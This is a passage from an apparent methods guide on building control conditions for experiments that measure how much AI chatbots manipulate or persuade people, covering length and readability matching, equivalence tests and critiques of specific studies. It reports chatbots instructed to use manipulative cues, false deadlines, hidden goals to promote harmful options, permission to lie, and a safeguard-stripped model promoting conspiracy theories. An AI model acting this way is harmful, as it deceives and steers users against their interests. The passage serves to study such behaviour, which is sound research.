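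*Expectation effects in working memory training* (Parong and colleagues, 2022) used a better design, with the same four cells as the headphone example. The researchers gave people either memory training or a control activity, and led them to expect either good or poor results. Both the training and the positive expectations produced larger gains, and the researchers detected no interaction between the two. So expectations can inflate a result even when the training also works.

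In a chatbot experiment, the participants' expectations that matter are usually about the study itself. A participant who debates taxes for ten minutes can guess that the researcher hopes the tax rating will change, while a participant who discusses cats has no reason to think so. Using a neutral conversation about taxes as the control reduces that difference. Researchers can also ask both groups, after the final rating, what they thought the study was about and whether they had expected to change their minds.

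### One extra item on a list

The therapy evidence compares different trials, and expectations are hard to observe. List experiments in surveys are a much simpler case because the only structural difference between the groups is one line of text. People report how many statements on a list are true of them without saying which. The control group might see four harmless statements, while the treatment group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as an admission of prejudice. If the control group averages 1.7 and the treatment group averages 1.9, the researcher concludes that the sensitive statement is true of 20% of people.

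But the treatment list is also longer than the control list. Ostwald and Riambau (2019), in *Placebo Statements in List Experiments*, tested whether length alone raises the number of statements people report as true. In a face-to-face survey in Singapore, they randomly gave 757 people four neutral statements and 492 people the same four plus a false one, that the prime minister had invited them to dinner at his official residence the following week. The averages should have been equal, but they were 1.72 for the four-statement list and 1.85 for the five-statement list. The usual calculation, which subtracts the first average from the second, would wrongly estimate that 13% of Singaporeans had been invited.

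Nearly all the inflation came from people with less schooling.

| Education | Four statements | Five statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or primary | 1.49 | 2.08 | 0.59 |
| Secondary | 1.70 | 1.83 | 0.13 |
| College or above | 1.74 | 1.74 | 0.00 |

Ostwald and Riambau suspect satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer without much thought. Someone who doesn't want to count may pick a number near the middle, which is higher for a longer list. The size of the effect in the first row is uncertain because only 98 people got the short list and 48 got the long one. The tests were also one-sided, which makes it easier to reach significance. Three earlier studies had mixed results, but Ostwald and Riambau pooled them and found inflation of about 0.08, as large as many effects that list experiments report.

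The remedy is to add a false statement to the control list so that both lists have the same length. The statement should be plausible enough not to distract people. Ostwald and Riambau suggest a statement about having spent last New Year's Eve at the top of the Eiffel Tower, and advise against one about being able to teleport. Similarly, replacing a false deadline with a harmless sentence keeps a control conversation the same length as the manipulative one, but an absurd sentence would distract people.

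The mechanism may not apply to studies of conversations, because a 0–100 slider has the same midpoint however long the conversation was. The uneven effect across groups is more worrying. A researcher who used the ordinary design in Singapore could have concluded that the sensitive attitude was far more common among people with little schooling. Similarly, if long messages tire some participants more than others, a study whose manipulative messages are longer than its control messages could wrongly report that those participants are especially easy to manipulate.

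## Building a control conversation matched in length, reading level and topic

The simplest way to build a control conversation that isolates the content effect is to copy the manipulative prompt and replace each instruction to manipulate with a harmless instruction of similar length. In the headphone shop, both prompts would give the assistant the same role, product list and greeting. The instruction to claim that only three pairs are left might become an instruction to mention that the shop has been open for three years.

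Both prompts should run on the same model, because models differ in how much they write. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the median first reply was 191 words for Claude, 151 for ChatGPT and 87 for Gemini.

The researcher then tries both chatbots on a small group of people, measures the conversations, adjusts the prompts and repeats this until the conversations are similar enough. Adjustments that have nothing to do with the manipulation should go into both prompts. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that adapt to their users. In a pilot with 119 people, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so the researchers changed the instructions in every condition, including the control, whose chatbot kept no information between sessions.

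### Length

The length of a conversation can mean the words per message, the number of messages or the total number of words. An assistant that writes 6 messages of 90 words and one that writes 18 messages of 30 words both produce 540 words, but the second sends the shopper three times as many messages.

The number of messages is the easiest feature to match, because the software can end every conversation after the same number. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), for example, the control dialogues and the standard persuasion dialogues all had four turns. Message length is harder to control. Researchers can state a length in the prompt, set a cap, regenerate messages until one fits, or copy the message lengths of another conversation, but each method can also change the content of the chatbot's messages.

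The easiest way to match length is to tell the model how long the text should be, but models follow such instructions only roughly. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 26 models for texts of between 16 and 8,192 words, giving either an exact length, a maximum or a minimum. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the average miss is the gap between the requested and actual length as a share of the requested length.

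| Model | Average miss, exact length | Score, exact length | Score, "at most" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 49.1 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30% | 55.4 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 60.0 | 96.1 |
| o3-mini | 13% | 75.4 | 99.5 |

These models are now old, and many of the targets were far longer than a chat message. Most models did better with short texts, though 8 of the 26 still scored below 60 on targets of 128 words or fewer. Part of the problem is that models estimate the length of their own text poorly. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a word count at the end of each text, one model repeated the requested number even when its text was a different length.

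Models also miss length targets in experiments on people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, some models consistently wrote messages longer than the length set in the prompt and others wrote shorter ones, so the researchers reset the target every day to bring each model's average to the intended length. Limiting the number of sentences controls length even less precisely. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, told chatbots to write no more than three or four sentences per message. GPT-4o averaged 47 words per turn in one of their experiments, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 66 in the next.

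Telling the neutral assistant to write more also changes the content. If it has 30 words of advice to give and must write 90, it has to add 60 words of something else. Shoppers learn more if it adds facts, and it may sound less confident if it adds caveats. The researcher can at least make the padding predictable by specifying it, for example as tips on looking after headphones.

A word cap is easier for models to follow, as the last column of the table shows, but it doesn't make the messages equally long. If the steering assistant usually writes 90 words and the neutral one stops at 40, both are within a 90-word cap. Caps can also remove the substance of a message, as with the lost factual claims in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. If the software enforces the cap by cutting the text off, messages may end mid-sentence, and participants may think the chatbot is broken.

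With regeneration, the software discards any draft whose word count falls outside a set range, such as 81 to 99 words for a target of 90. If a quarter of drafts pass, each message takes four attempts on average. Writing ten drafts at once is quicker but still leaves about 6% of messages without an acceptable draft (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06), so the researcher needs a rule for those, such as sending the draft closest to the target length. If the pass rate differs between the two chatbots, one group waits longer for replies unless the software sends every reply after the same delay.

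The surviving drafts may also be unrepresentative. If the steering assistant's pushiest messages tend to be its longest, a strict limit on length differences would remove them, and the experiment would test a milder manipulation than the prompt normally produces. Counting the tactics in both the discarded and the surviving drafts would show whether this has happened.

In yoking, each control conversation copies the message lengths of a particular treatment conversation. If the steering assistant sent one shopper messages of 80, 95 and 60 words, the neutral assistant aims for the same three lengths with another shopper and then ends the conversation. Researchers still have to enforce these targets through an instruction or regeneration. But yoking equalises all three measures of length, and it matches their spread as well as their averages. Two sets of messages can both average 51 words even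 if every message in one set has 51 words, while half the messages in the other have 20 and half have 82.

The drawback is that the first shopper partly caused those lengths. The 95-word message may have answered a complicated question about noise cancelling. If the second shopper only asks whether the headphones come in blue, a 95-word answer will seem odd, and the neutral assistant will seem worse at conversation than it is. Only the control chatbot faces this constraint. A fairer version would collect sets of message lengths from pilot conversations and randomly assign one set to each participant in both groups.

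With any matching method, the researcher has to choose which chatbot to change. If the steering assistant writes 90-word messages and the neutral assistant writes 30-word messages, lengthening the neutral assistant's messages leaves the steering assistant as it was, which makes sense if the study is about a product that people already use. Shortening the steering assistant's messages creates a different manipulative chatbot, whose tactics may work less well.

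### Reading level

Two 90-word messages can differ greatly in how hard they are to read. A common measure is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the American school grade that a reader needs in order to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

A passage of 100 words with 5 sentences and 150 syllables has 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word, so its grade is

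0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 9.9.

If the passage has 10 sentences and 140 syllables instead, the grade is

0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × 1.4 − 15.59 = 4.8.

To match conversations on reading level, a researcher can ask both chatbots to write for the same grade and then score all of each chatbot's messages in a conversation together, since a single message is too short for a stable score. Scores also depend on the software. If a chatbot writes a bulleted list without full stops, one program may count it as a single long sentence and another may count each item as its own sentence. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) therefore advises researchers to record which readability library and version they used. It also warns that the Flesch–Kincaid grade isn't comparable with the older Flesch Reading Ease score, which weights the same two inputs differently.

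According to *Readability Reconsidered* (2025), the US Navy defined these formulas to judge its technical material. They measure very little of what makes a text hard to read. Reversing the order of the words in every sentence would leave the grade unchanged. Joining the ten short sentences above into five pairs with semicolons would raise it from 4.8 to 8.7 without changing a word. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), a survey of ways to score text automatically, warns that readability formulas can give inaccurate or misleading results.

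Eye tracking gives better evidence of what automatic readability measures miss. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 638 adults reading paragraphs from newspaper articles. Each participant read a random half of the paragraphs in their original form and the rest in a version that language teachers had simplified. The recordings showed how long people looked at each word, how many words they skipped and how often they looked back.

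The more simplifying a paragraph eases reading, the more a good readability score should fall. Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested 20 scoring methods this way, including the Flesch–Kincaid grade, two commercial systems and several large language models. The correlations tended to be low, and many were not statistically significant. Simple properties of the words, such as their length and how common they are, generally did better. The best overall was surprisal, which measures how unexpected each word is given the words before it. A small language model can calculate surprisal, so researchers could easily report it alongside the Flesch–Kincaid grade.

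Most of the readability measures, especially the traditional formulas, appeared to work better for comparing different texts than for comparing two versions of the same text. This suggests that their scores partly reflect a text's topic. A control conversation about the medical system might therefore score as harder than one about cats even if the chatbot writes in the same style. Matching reading grades across topics could then make the styles less alike.

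Changing the reading level also tends to change the length. The simplified paragraphs had almost as many sentences as the originals, but the sentences were shorter, so the average paragraph fell from 120 words to 97. The shorter sentences alone would lower the Flesch–Kincaid grade by about 1.5. A researcher who simplifies a chatbot's messages therefore has to measure their length again, and adding a sentence to restore the length may add information.

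Gruteke Klein and colleagues measured reading, and there seems to be little direct evidence on whether reading level changes how persuasive a chatbot is. Matching the reading level is an easy precaution, but it probably deserves less effort than matching the amount of information, whose association with persuasion is better documented.

### Topic

Two conversations can cover the same topic but present different facts and options. Suppose one assistant steers shoppers toward an overpriced pair of headphones, while a neutral assistant explains how noise cancelling works. Both discuss headphones, but the neutral assistant's shoppers may never hear that the overpriced pair has a 30-hour battery, or that the pair exists. People rarely choose a product they haven't heard of, so a difference in options can produce a large gap in purchases without any manipulation.

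The researcher can keep the topic matched by giving both chatbots the same sheet of products and facts, and telling each to mention every product at least once. The steering assistant then adds its tactics to the shared material. But a seller can also steer people by leaving out competing products. If the researcher counts this as a tactic, these instructions remove part of the manipulation, so the researcher should match only the subject and the list of options available in the shop.

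Instructions alone don't guarantee that the conversations stay on topic, because participants can change the subject. The most direct check is to have people read the transcripts, without knowing which group they came from, and list the facts and options in each. If two people read the same transcripts, researchers can measure how often they agree. However, anyone who reads a false deadline can guess the group. One remedy is to have someone else extract the facts, so that the raters compare only the lists.

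Suppose the steering assistant mentions ten facts and the neutral one mentions eight, six of which are the same. Between them they mention 12 different facts, so the overlap is 6/12, or 50%. Software can do much of this comparison. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, an automated process extracted the factual claims from every message and checked them by searching the web. A similar process could compare the claims in two conditions.

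Embedding similarity is a cheaper check. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison between two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The result is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction and near 0 if they have little in common. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, replies from the same chatbot to different participants had an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, while the participants' messages averaged 0.49 to 0.56. Each chatbot therefore gave different participants much the same reply.

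Embedding similarity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. A researcher could compare the similarity between treatment and control messages with the similarity among treatment messages. High similarity between treatment and control would suggest that they share a topic, but it would be weak evidence that they contain the same facts or give the same advice. For example, "Buy the cheap pair, not the expensive pair" and "Buy the expensive pair, not the cheap pair" give opposite advice but would probably get similar embeddings because they contain the same words.

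A language model can also be the judge. Shi and colleagues did this in a 28-day study with 981 people, who talked to ChatGPT each day about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. GPT-4o summarised each conversation in one sentence, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini assigned the summary to a category. In the personal condition, 43.1% of conversations were categorised as "Emotional Support & Empathy", compared with 9.6% when people chose their own topics and almost none in the non-personal condition.

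They wanted the topics to differ, and the check confirmed that they did. In a matched experiment, the researcher would hope for similar percentages in both groups. The results also show how far an assigned topic can be from the actual conversation, because more than half of the conversations in the personal condition fell into other categories. (Some of these may still have been personal, since the categories described the kind of conversation and not how private it was.)

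Topic also affected the outcome. Everyone used the same model, but the share of people who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% in the personal condition and fell from 20.2% to 19.0% in the non-personal condition. An experimenter who used personal topics with a manipulative chatbot and non-personal topics with the control chatbot could easily mistake this difference for an effect of manipulation.

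A one-sentence summary discards nearly all the facts, so this method can check whether conversations match in subject but not in information. Model judges also make mistakes. Shi and colleagues used human annotators to validate the results of separate classifiers, which detected behaviours such as expressing empathy. A topic classifier needs the same validation, preferably with transcripts from every condition. For example, a judge that mistakes emotional manipulation for emotional support will report a difference in topic when only the tactics differ.

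### Reporting how well the conversations match

Readers can judge the match only if the researcher reports it for each feature. A standardised mean difference (SMD) divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the feature:

SMD = (M₁ − M₂) / √((SD₁² + SD₂²) / 2).

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' averages, and SD₁ and SD₂ are their standard deviations. Dividing by the spread makes features with different units, such as words and turns, comparable. In addition to the 28-day study, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to five-minute conversations with an AI or a human listener. Their reported averages and standard deviations give the following SMDs.

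| Feature | AI listener, mean (SD) | Human listener, mean (SD) | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges per conversation | 12.2 (4.7) | 11.4 (4.0) | 0.2 |
| Listener's words per turn | 56.6 (14.9) | 14.7 (5.8) | 3.7 |
| Participant's words per turn | 28.7 (16.8) | 21.0 (10.3) | 0.6 |

The number of exchanges was similar, but the AI wrote nearly four times as much per turn as the human listeners, even though they had equivalent instructions. Participants also wrote more to the AI, perhaps because it wrote more to them. Researchers can't control the participants' side of the conversation by rule, but they can report it.

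Researchers commonly treat a standardized mean difference (SMD) below 0.1 as negligible. The same threshold applies to every feature, but a small difference in a feature that strongly affects beliefs can bias the comparison more than a large difference in one that affects them weakly.

Researchers often test each feature for a significant difference and call the groups comparable if they find none. But failing to detect a difference doesn't prove the groups are equal. Suppose 50 steering conversations average 90 words per message and 50 neutral ones average 82, with a standard deviation of 30 in both groups. The difference isn't significant (p = 0.19), but its 90% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 18 words, so the data are compatible with anything from no difference to one of about 18 words.

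*Deflecting the Value Compass* reports no significant difference in how much participants typed to the three chatbots. It also gives the smallest ratio the test could reliably detect, about 1.4, which is more informative than a p-value alone. If one group had typed 20% more than another, the test would probably have missed it.

An equivalence test presumes that a difference large enough to matter exists until the data rule it out. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference she is willing to ignore. She then runs two tests, one to rule out a difference at or above the upper limit and one to rule out a difference at or below the lower limit. If she can rule out both at the 5% level, she concludes that the true difference lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. With a margin of 10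 words, the example above fails because the interval extends to 18.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still be small enough to pass an equivalence test. The AI conversations in the table averaged 0.8 more exchanges than the human ones. With 529 and 415 conversations, that difference is significant, but its 90% confidence interval is about 0.3 to 1.3. If the researchers had set a margin of two exchanges in advance, the conversations would have counted as equivalent in number of exchanges.

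The margin should depend on how much the feature could change the outcome. Suppose the short messages in the first four-cell table have 30 words and the long ones have 90. The extra 60 words add 4 pp, so if the effect is proportional, a difference of 10 words adds about 0.7 pp, nearly a quarter of the 3 pp the researcher is trying to measure. A margin of 5 words would limit the error to about 0.3 pp. Nobody knows the effect of length this precisely, but a rough estimate from a pilot is a better basis for the margin than whether the data happen to fit it.

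### How many participants a matched comparison needs

The rough formula for therapy trials also applies to chatbot studies. In full, the number needed in each of two equal groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / difference)² ≈ 15.7 × (SD / difference)².

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. (The earlier formula rounds 15.7 to 16.) If ratings on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the formula gives these numbers:

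| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 7 points | 200 |
| 4 points | 613 |
| 3 points | 1,090 |
| 2 points | 2,450 |

The team that compared unmatched headphone assistants needed only 400 people in total to find a 7-point gap, but it would need almost 2,200 to detect the 3 points that manipulation contributes.

Asking for a rating before the conversation can considerably reduce the sample size needed. If the first and second ratings correlate at r, adjusting for the first multiplies the required sample by about 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier is 0.36, and the number per group needed to detect a 2-point difference falls from 2,450 to about 880.

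The calculation should start from the smallest effect that would matter, not the effect an earlier, unmatched study reported. *Tailored to you* set that threshold at 0.30 standard deviations and aimed for 380 people per condition, which gave at least a 90% chance of detecting it after correcting for multiple tests. On the scale above, 0.30 standard deviations is 7.5 points. That threshold may be sensible for the effects of a personalised chatbot, but a study of that size would probably miss a 2-point effect of manipulative content.

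## Experiments with static text or another conversation as the control

### Information cards

Reading a fixed text is the control least like a conversation, apart from doing nothing. Akbulut and colleagues used it in nine Google DeepMind studies of manipulation, which compared the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with one-sided information cards. The studies included 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered three domains: public policy, finance and health. In each domain, about a third of the people read the cards. Another third talked to the model under explicit steering, which included instructions to use manipulative cues, and the rest talked to it under non-explicit steering, which left those instructions out.

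Participants first gave a rating from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated a national policy, such as a reform of India's farm subsidies. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health, they chose between two invented supplements, one more effective and one with fewer side effects. They then either exchanged at least five turns with the model or turned over six cards. In finance and health, three cards had points in favour of one option and three had points against the other. Finally, participants gave their rating again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

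The researchers counted two kinds of belief change. A belief flipped if someone started on one side of 50 and ended on the other, the side favoured by the model or the cards. A belief strengthened if someone started at 50 or on the favoured side and moved further in that direction. Someone near the midpoint can flip by moving the slider two points, so some beliefs will flip whatever people read. The control group shows roughly how many.

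| Domain | Model compared with cards | Explicit compared with non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions strengthened and flipped more beliefs, and led more people to sign a petition | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both versions strengthened and flipped more beliefs, and led more people to invest their bonus | Explicit steering strengthened more beliefs |
| Health | Explicit steering flipped more beliefs; non-explicit steering strengthened fewer | Explicit steering flipped more beliefs |

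In policy and finance, then, talking to the model changed people more than reading six cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conversation let people engage more deeply with the technical details of the investment task. If so, part of the model's advantage in finance came from explaining things, which an honest adviser would also do.

The last column is more informative about manipulation, because both groups had a conversation. Akbulut and colleagues measured four outcomes in each of three domains and report a significant difference between explicit and non-explicit steering in only two of the twelve. The instructions did change the model's behavior. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies under explicit steering contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Even so, what people believed or did about the policies did not differ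 detectably between the two groups.

These tactics may add little to an ordinary one-sided argument. They may also persuade some people and annoy others. Consistent with this, some of the study's correlations between individual tactics and outcomes are positive and others are negative. Akbulut and colleagues counted the cues only in the policy conversations, so we don't know how much more manipulative the model was in the health conversations, where explicit steering did flip more beliefs. The non-explicit prompt also told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone, so the comparison tests the combined effect of manipulative cues and permission to mislead.

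### How a persuasive control changes the result

The model looked least effective in health, but the health cards were also unusually effective. Akbulut and colleagues think the way the cards were presented may explain this. The health cards appeared as reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards summarised analysts' opinions and the policy cards summarised search results. Readers may have found other customers more convincing than analysts or search results.

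Readers can easily underestimate the effect of a stronger control because the study reports odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If 40% of people flip after talking to the model, the odds are 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. The odds ratio is this number divided by the odds in the control group. In the following invented example, the model flips 40% of people in both rows, and only the share flipped by the cards changes.

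| Share who flip after reading the cards | Odds ratio for the model | Difference | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.67 | 20 pp | about 80 |
| 35% | 1.24 | 5 pp | about 1,470 |

The last column gives the sample needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With more persuasive cards, an equally persuasive model looks much weaker, and a study with several hundred people per group would probably find no significant effect at all. (An odds ratio of 2.67 also doesn't mean that people were 2.67 times as likely to flip. In the first row they were twice as likely.)

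A ranking of domains by odds ratio therefore depends partly on the cards used in each domain. The model may have been less persuasive about health, perhaps because of its safeguards on medical topics, and participants also rated it as less engaging there. But the comparison can't show whether the health result reflects a less persuasive model or more persuasive cards. Using the same card format in every domain would have removed one difference, and testing several sets of cards per domain would have shown how much the choice of cards matters.

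Comparing the two versions of the model with each other avoids the problem. If the odds of flipping are e under explicit steering, n under non-explicit steering and b after reading the cards, then

(e / b) / (n / b) = e / n.

The odds for the cards cancel, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the cards were.

Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 tests, but these tests pooled the conditions. They show that people in different countries changed their beliefs or acted at different rates, but not that the model's advantage over the cards differed between countries, because people in one country might be more willing to move a slider after reading anything.

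### Conversations about something else

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, GPT-5 tried to persuade participants about a statement they were rating. Control participants rated one statement while discussing another. For example, they might rate the claim that social media make people stupid while discussing the claim that dogs are better than cats. All the participants were from the United States, and each had one conversation.

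In the three persuasion groups, 32 people had a text conversation with GPT-5 about a standard debate topic, 24 spoke aloud to it, and 106 discussed a real decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job. All three groups moved toward GPT-5's position significantly more than the control group did, though the control group had only nine people.

A control group of nine can be enough to detect a difference if its members all respond alike, and these nine probably did. The researchers used Welch's test, which adjusts for unequal spread between groups, so the published test statistics imply that ratings in the control group varied about a third as much as in the persuasion groups. This makes sense, since a conversation about dogs gives nobody a reason to change their mind about social media. A group of nine can still easily miss rarer reactions. If one person in ten makes a large shift after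 any conversation, there is a 39% chance that nobody in a group of nine will do so (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39).

GPT-5 argued for the statement if a participant's first rating was 50 or below, and against it otherwise. People who give an extreme first rating tend to give a more moderate second one, partly because some extreme ratings are slips or reflect a passing mood. That shift is always toward the side GPT-5 argued, so the study needed a control group to separate it from persuasion. The control group should show the same shift, and subtracting its average change removes it.

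That works best for the 32 people with standard topics, whose conversations had four turns, like those in the control group. The people discussing their own decisions had conversations of two to ten turns, and they rated a statement about their own lives while the control group rated standard ones. Views on leaving a job may drift by a different amount than views on social media. The researchers also recruited some groups at different times and filled them by quota, and advise caution in comparing them.

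The biggest difference between an off-topic control group, however large, and the persuasion group is that the control group receives none of the information in the persuasive conversation. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) describe experiments on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, AI agents persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Comparing those conversations with a chat about dogs would not separate the effect of the facts from the effect of any manipulation that came with them.

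Chatbots can change people's opinions without being instructed to persuade. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to discuss either a policy topic or travel with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters got a policy topic, and the researchers encouraged them to treat the model as a discussion partner. Each participant sent two to ten messages. The policy discussions changed opinions significantly compared with the travel chats, though less than in earlier research where the models were instructed to persuade.

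Half of the twelve topics in this study were about how chatbots should behave. Ten minutes with a chatbot might change someone's views on chatbots even if the conversation is about travel, so Hewitt and colleagues needed a control group that also talked to one. They also found that people's opinions were significantly more spread out after the policy discussions than before, but the increase was not significantly greater than the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). The before-and-after result alone would therefore have been weak evidence that the discussions polarised anyone.

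The study mainly aimed to compare the models' influence with that of deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses policies. On average, the models moved opinions on the 65 proposals in directions similar to those in earlier polls, but the researchers found no such pattern in the travel group. They conclude that the changes came from discussing the issue, rather than from thinking about it independently or simply talking to a chatbot.

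The travel chats are reasonable evidence against the last of these explanations but much weaker evidence against independent thought. Both groups rated the proposals beforehand, which may have started them thinking, but the travel group then discussed travel. Another control group could have spent ten minutes writing about the policy without a partner. A smaller, statistical weakness is that the travel group was a third the size of the discussion group, so its averages were noisier and a real pattern would have been harder to detect.

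### A neutral agent on the same topic

Ordinary discussion can change opinions, so a natural way to isolate the effect of steering is to have the control group discuss the same topic with a neutral agent. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, did this with 233 people and three agents that all ran on GPT-4o. Each person considered three hypothetical problems, either financial (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as a conflict with a friend). Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated all four options from 1 to 10, talked to an agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

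The neutral agent had instructions to give unbiased help in the user's interest. A second agent had a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option and a scoring system that rewarded it for success. A third had the same goal and scoring system plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. All three agents received the user's scores on a short personality test.

The following changes in average ratings come from subtracting the published averages before the conversation from those after it.

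| Option and problem | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best option, financial | +1.00 | −0.60 | −1.34 |
| Best option, emotional | +1.03 | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| Promoted harmful option, financial | +0.21 | +1.50 | +1.66 |
| Promoted harmful option, emotional | −0.29 | +1.44 | +0.62 |

The neutral agent raised people's rating of the best option by about a point, as a good adviser should. For emotional problems, the gap between the neutral agent and the hidden-goal agent on this rating was therefore 1.20 points (1.03 + 0.17), although the hidden-goal agent's group had lowered its rating by only 0.17. Most of the gap came from help that only the neutral agent's group received. By contrast, most of the gap in ratings of the harmful option that the hidden-goal agent promoted came from people rating it higher after talking to that agent.

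As in the headphone shop, the size of the harm depends on what the manipulative agent replaces. People who would otherwise have decided alone may lose much less than 1.20 points, but we can't tell from this experiment how much they would lose, because it had no group that rated the options twice without a conversation.

Sabour and colleagues also counted how often people switched to a harmful option. For financial problems, their results section gives 28.3% with the neutral agent, 61.4% with the hidden-goal agent and 59.6% with the agent that also had the list of tactics. The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two. The results section's figures are probably right, because they add up to 100% with the other categories reported there. They put the estimated effect of the hidden goal at 33.1 points, compared with 26.5 using the abstract's figures. For emotional problems, the abstract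 and results section agree on 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%.

More than a quarter of the people with a neutral adviser switched to a harmful financial option. Sabour and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's own biases explain this. But their definition of such a switch also includes moving from one harmful option to another, so some of these switches may be ordinary changes people make when they rate four unfamiliar products twice.

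The two manipulative agents produced almost the same share of harmful switches, and the researchers conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm without sophisticated tactics. The claim that a hidden goal can cause harm is well supported, but the evidence that tactics add nothing is much weaker. Each financial group supplied only 114 answers, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two agents runs from about 14 percentage points fewer harmful switches with the list of tactics to 11 more. Each person gave three answers, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

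The hidden-goal agent didn't have the list, but it was instructed to reason about the user's emotions and vulnerabilities before replying, and it could use tactics it already knew. The researchers classified the tactics only for the agent with the list, so the two agents may have behaved much alike. The list could also have made the steering more obvious. When participants gave their impressions after the financial problems, 29% of those with the agent that had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those with the hidden-goal agent and none of those with the neutral agent. Suspicion might have cancelled some of the benefit of better tactics.

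Sabour and colleagues compared the groups on one structural feature, the number of turns, and found no significant difference. The average was 10.7, just above the required minimum of ten, so most people apparently stopped as soon as they could. They conclude that the length of the interaction does not explain the results. But they don't report how many words the agents wrote, and an agent with a hidden goal and a scoring system may well write more per turn than one instructed to be helpful.

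### Arguing for and against the same claim

A mirror-image design deals with this problem by giving both agents an equally ambitious goal. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against the theory, and told the model it was allowed to lie.

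The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had been further trained to remove nearly all its safeguards. Belief in the theory started at about 55 on a 0–100 scale. It rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it.

Suppose that any conversation about the theory changes belief by n points, through the effort of explaining it, for example, or the novelty of talking to an AI. Let u be the effect of the push upward and d the effect of the push downward. Then

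n + u = 13.6 and n − d = −12.1.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives u + d = 25.7. The common effect n has cancelled, so the model clearly influenced people in the directions it was told to. But Costello and colleagues also wanted to know whether truth has an advantage, and for this they compared the sizes of the two effects. Adding the equations gives

u − d = 1.5 − 2n.

Here the common effect, n, counts twice instead of canceling. If n is zero, promoting and debunking were almost equally effective. If any conversation would have lowered belief by 2 points, promoting was 5.5 points more effective than debunking. If any conversation would have raised belief by 2 points, debunking was 2.5 points more effective.

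Costello and colleagues didn't include a group that had no conversation, because people in earlier experiments hardly changed their beliefs after talking to an AI about something unrelated. That result makes a large drift in belief over time unlikely, but an off-topic chat doesn't measure the effect of discussing the theory. A group that discussed the theory with a neutral partner would have let them estimate n, although such a partner might well mention evidence against the theory.

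### Why the two conversations still differed

The conversations were not mirror images of each other, even though the instructions were. People rated the promoting model higher for telling them things they hadn't heard before (6.2 against 5.1 on a ten-point scale) and for the quality of its arguments (4.1 against 3.8 on a five-point scale). They also found it more collaborative, but not less biased.

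Part of the reason is that participants each picked a theory they found at least partly believable, so the debunking model had to contradict them while the promoting model could agree. Arguments for a conspiracy theory may also be more surprising than arguments against it. Finally, being allowed to lie helped the promoting model more, because the theories were mostly false and it had fewer true arguments to use. In the first experiment, an automated fact-check rated 26.5% of the promoting model's relevant claims clearly false, compared with 11.8% of the debunking model's.

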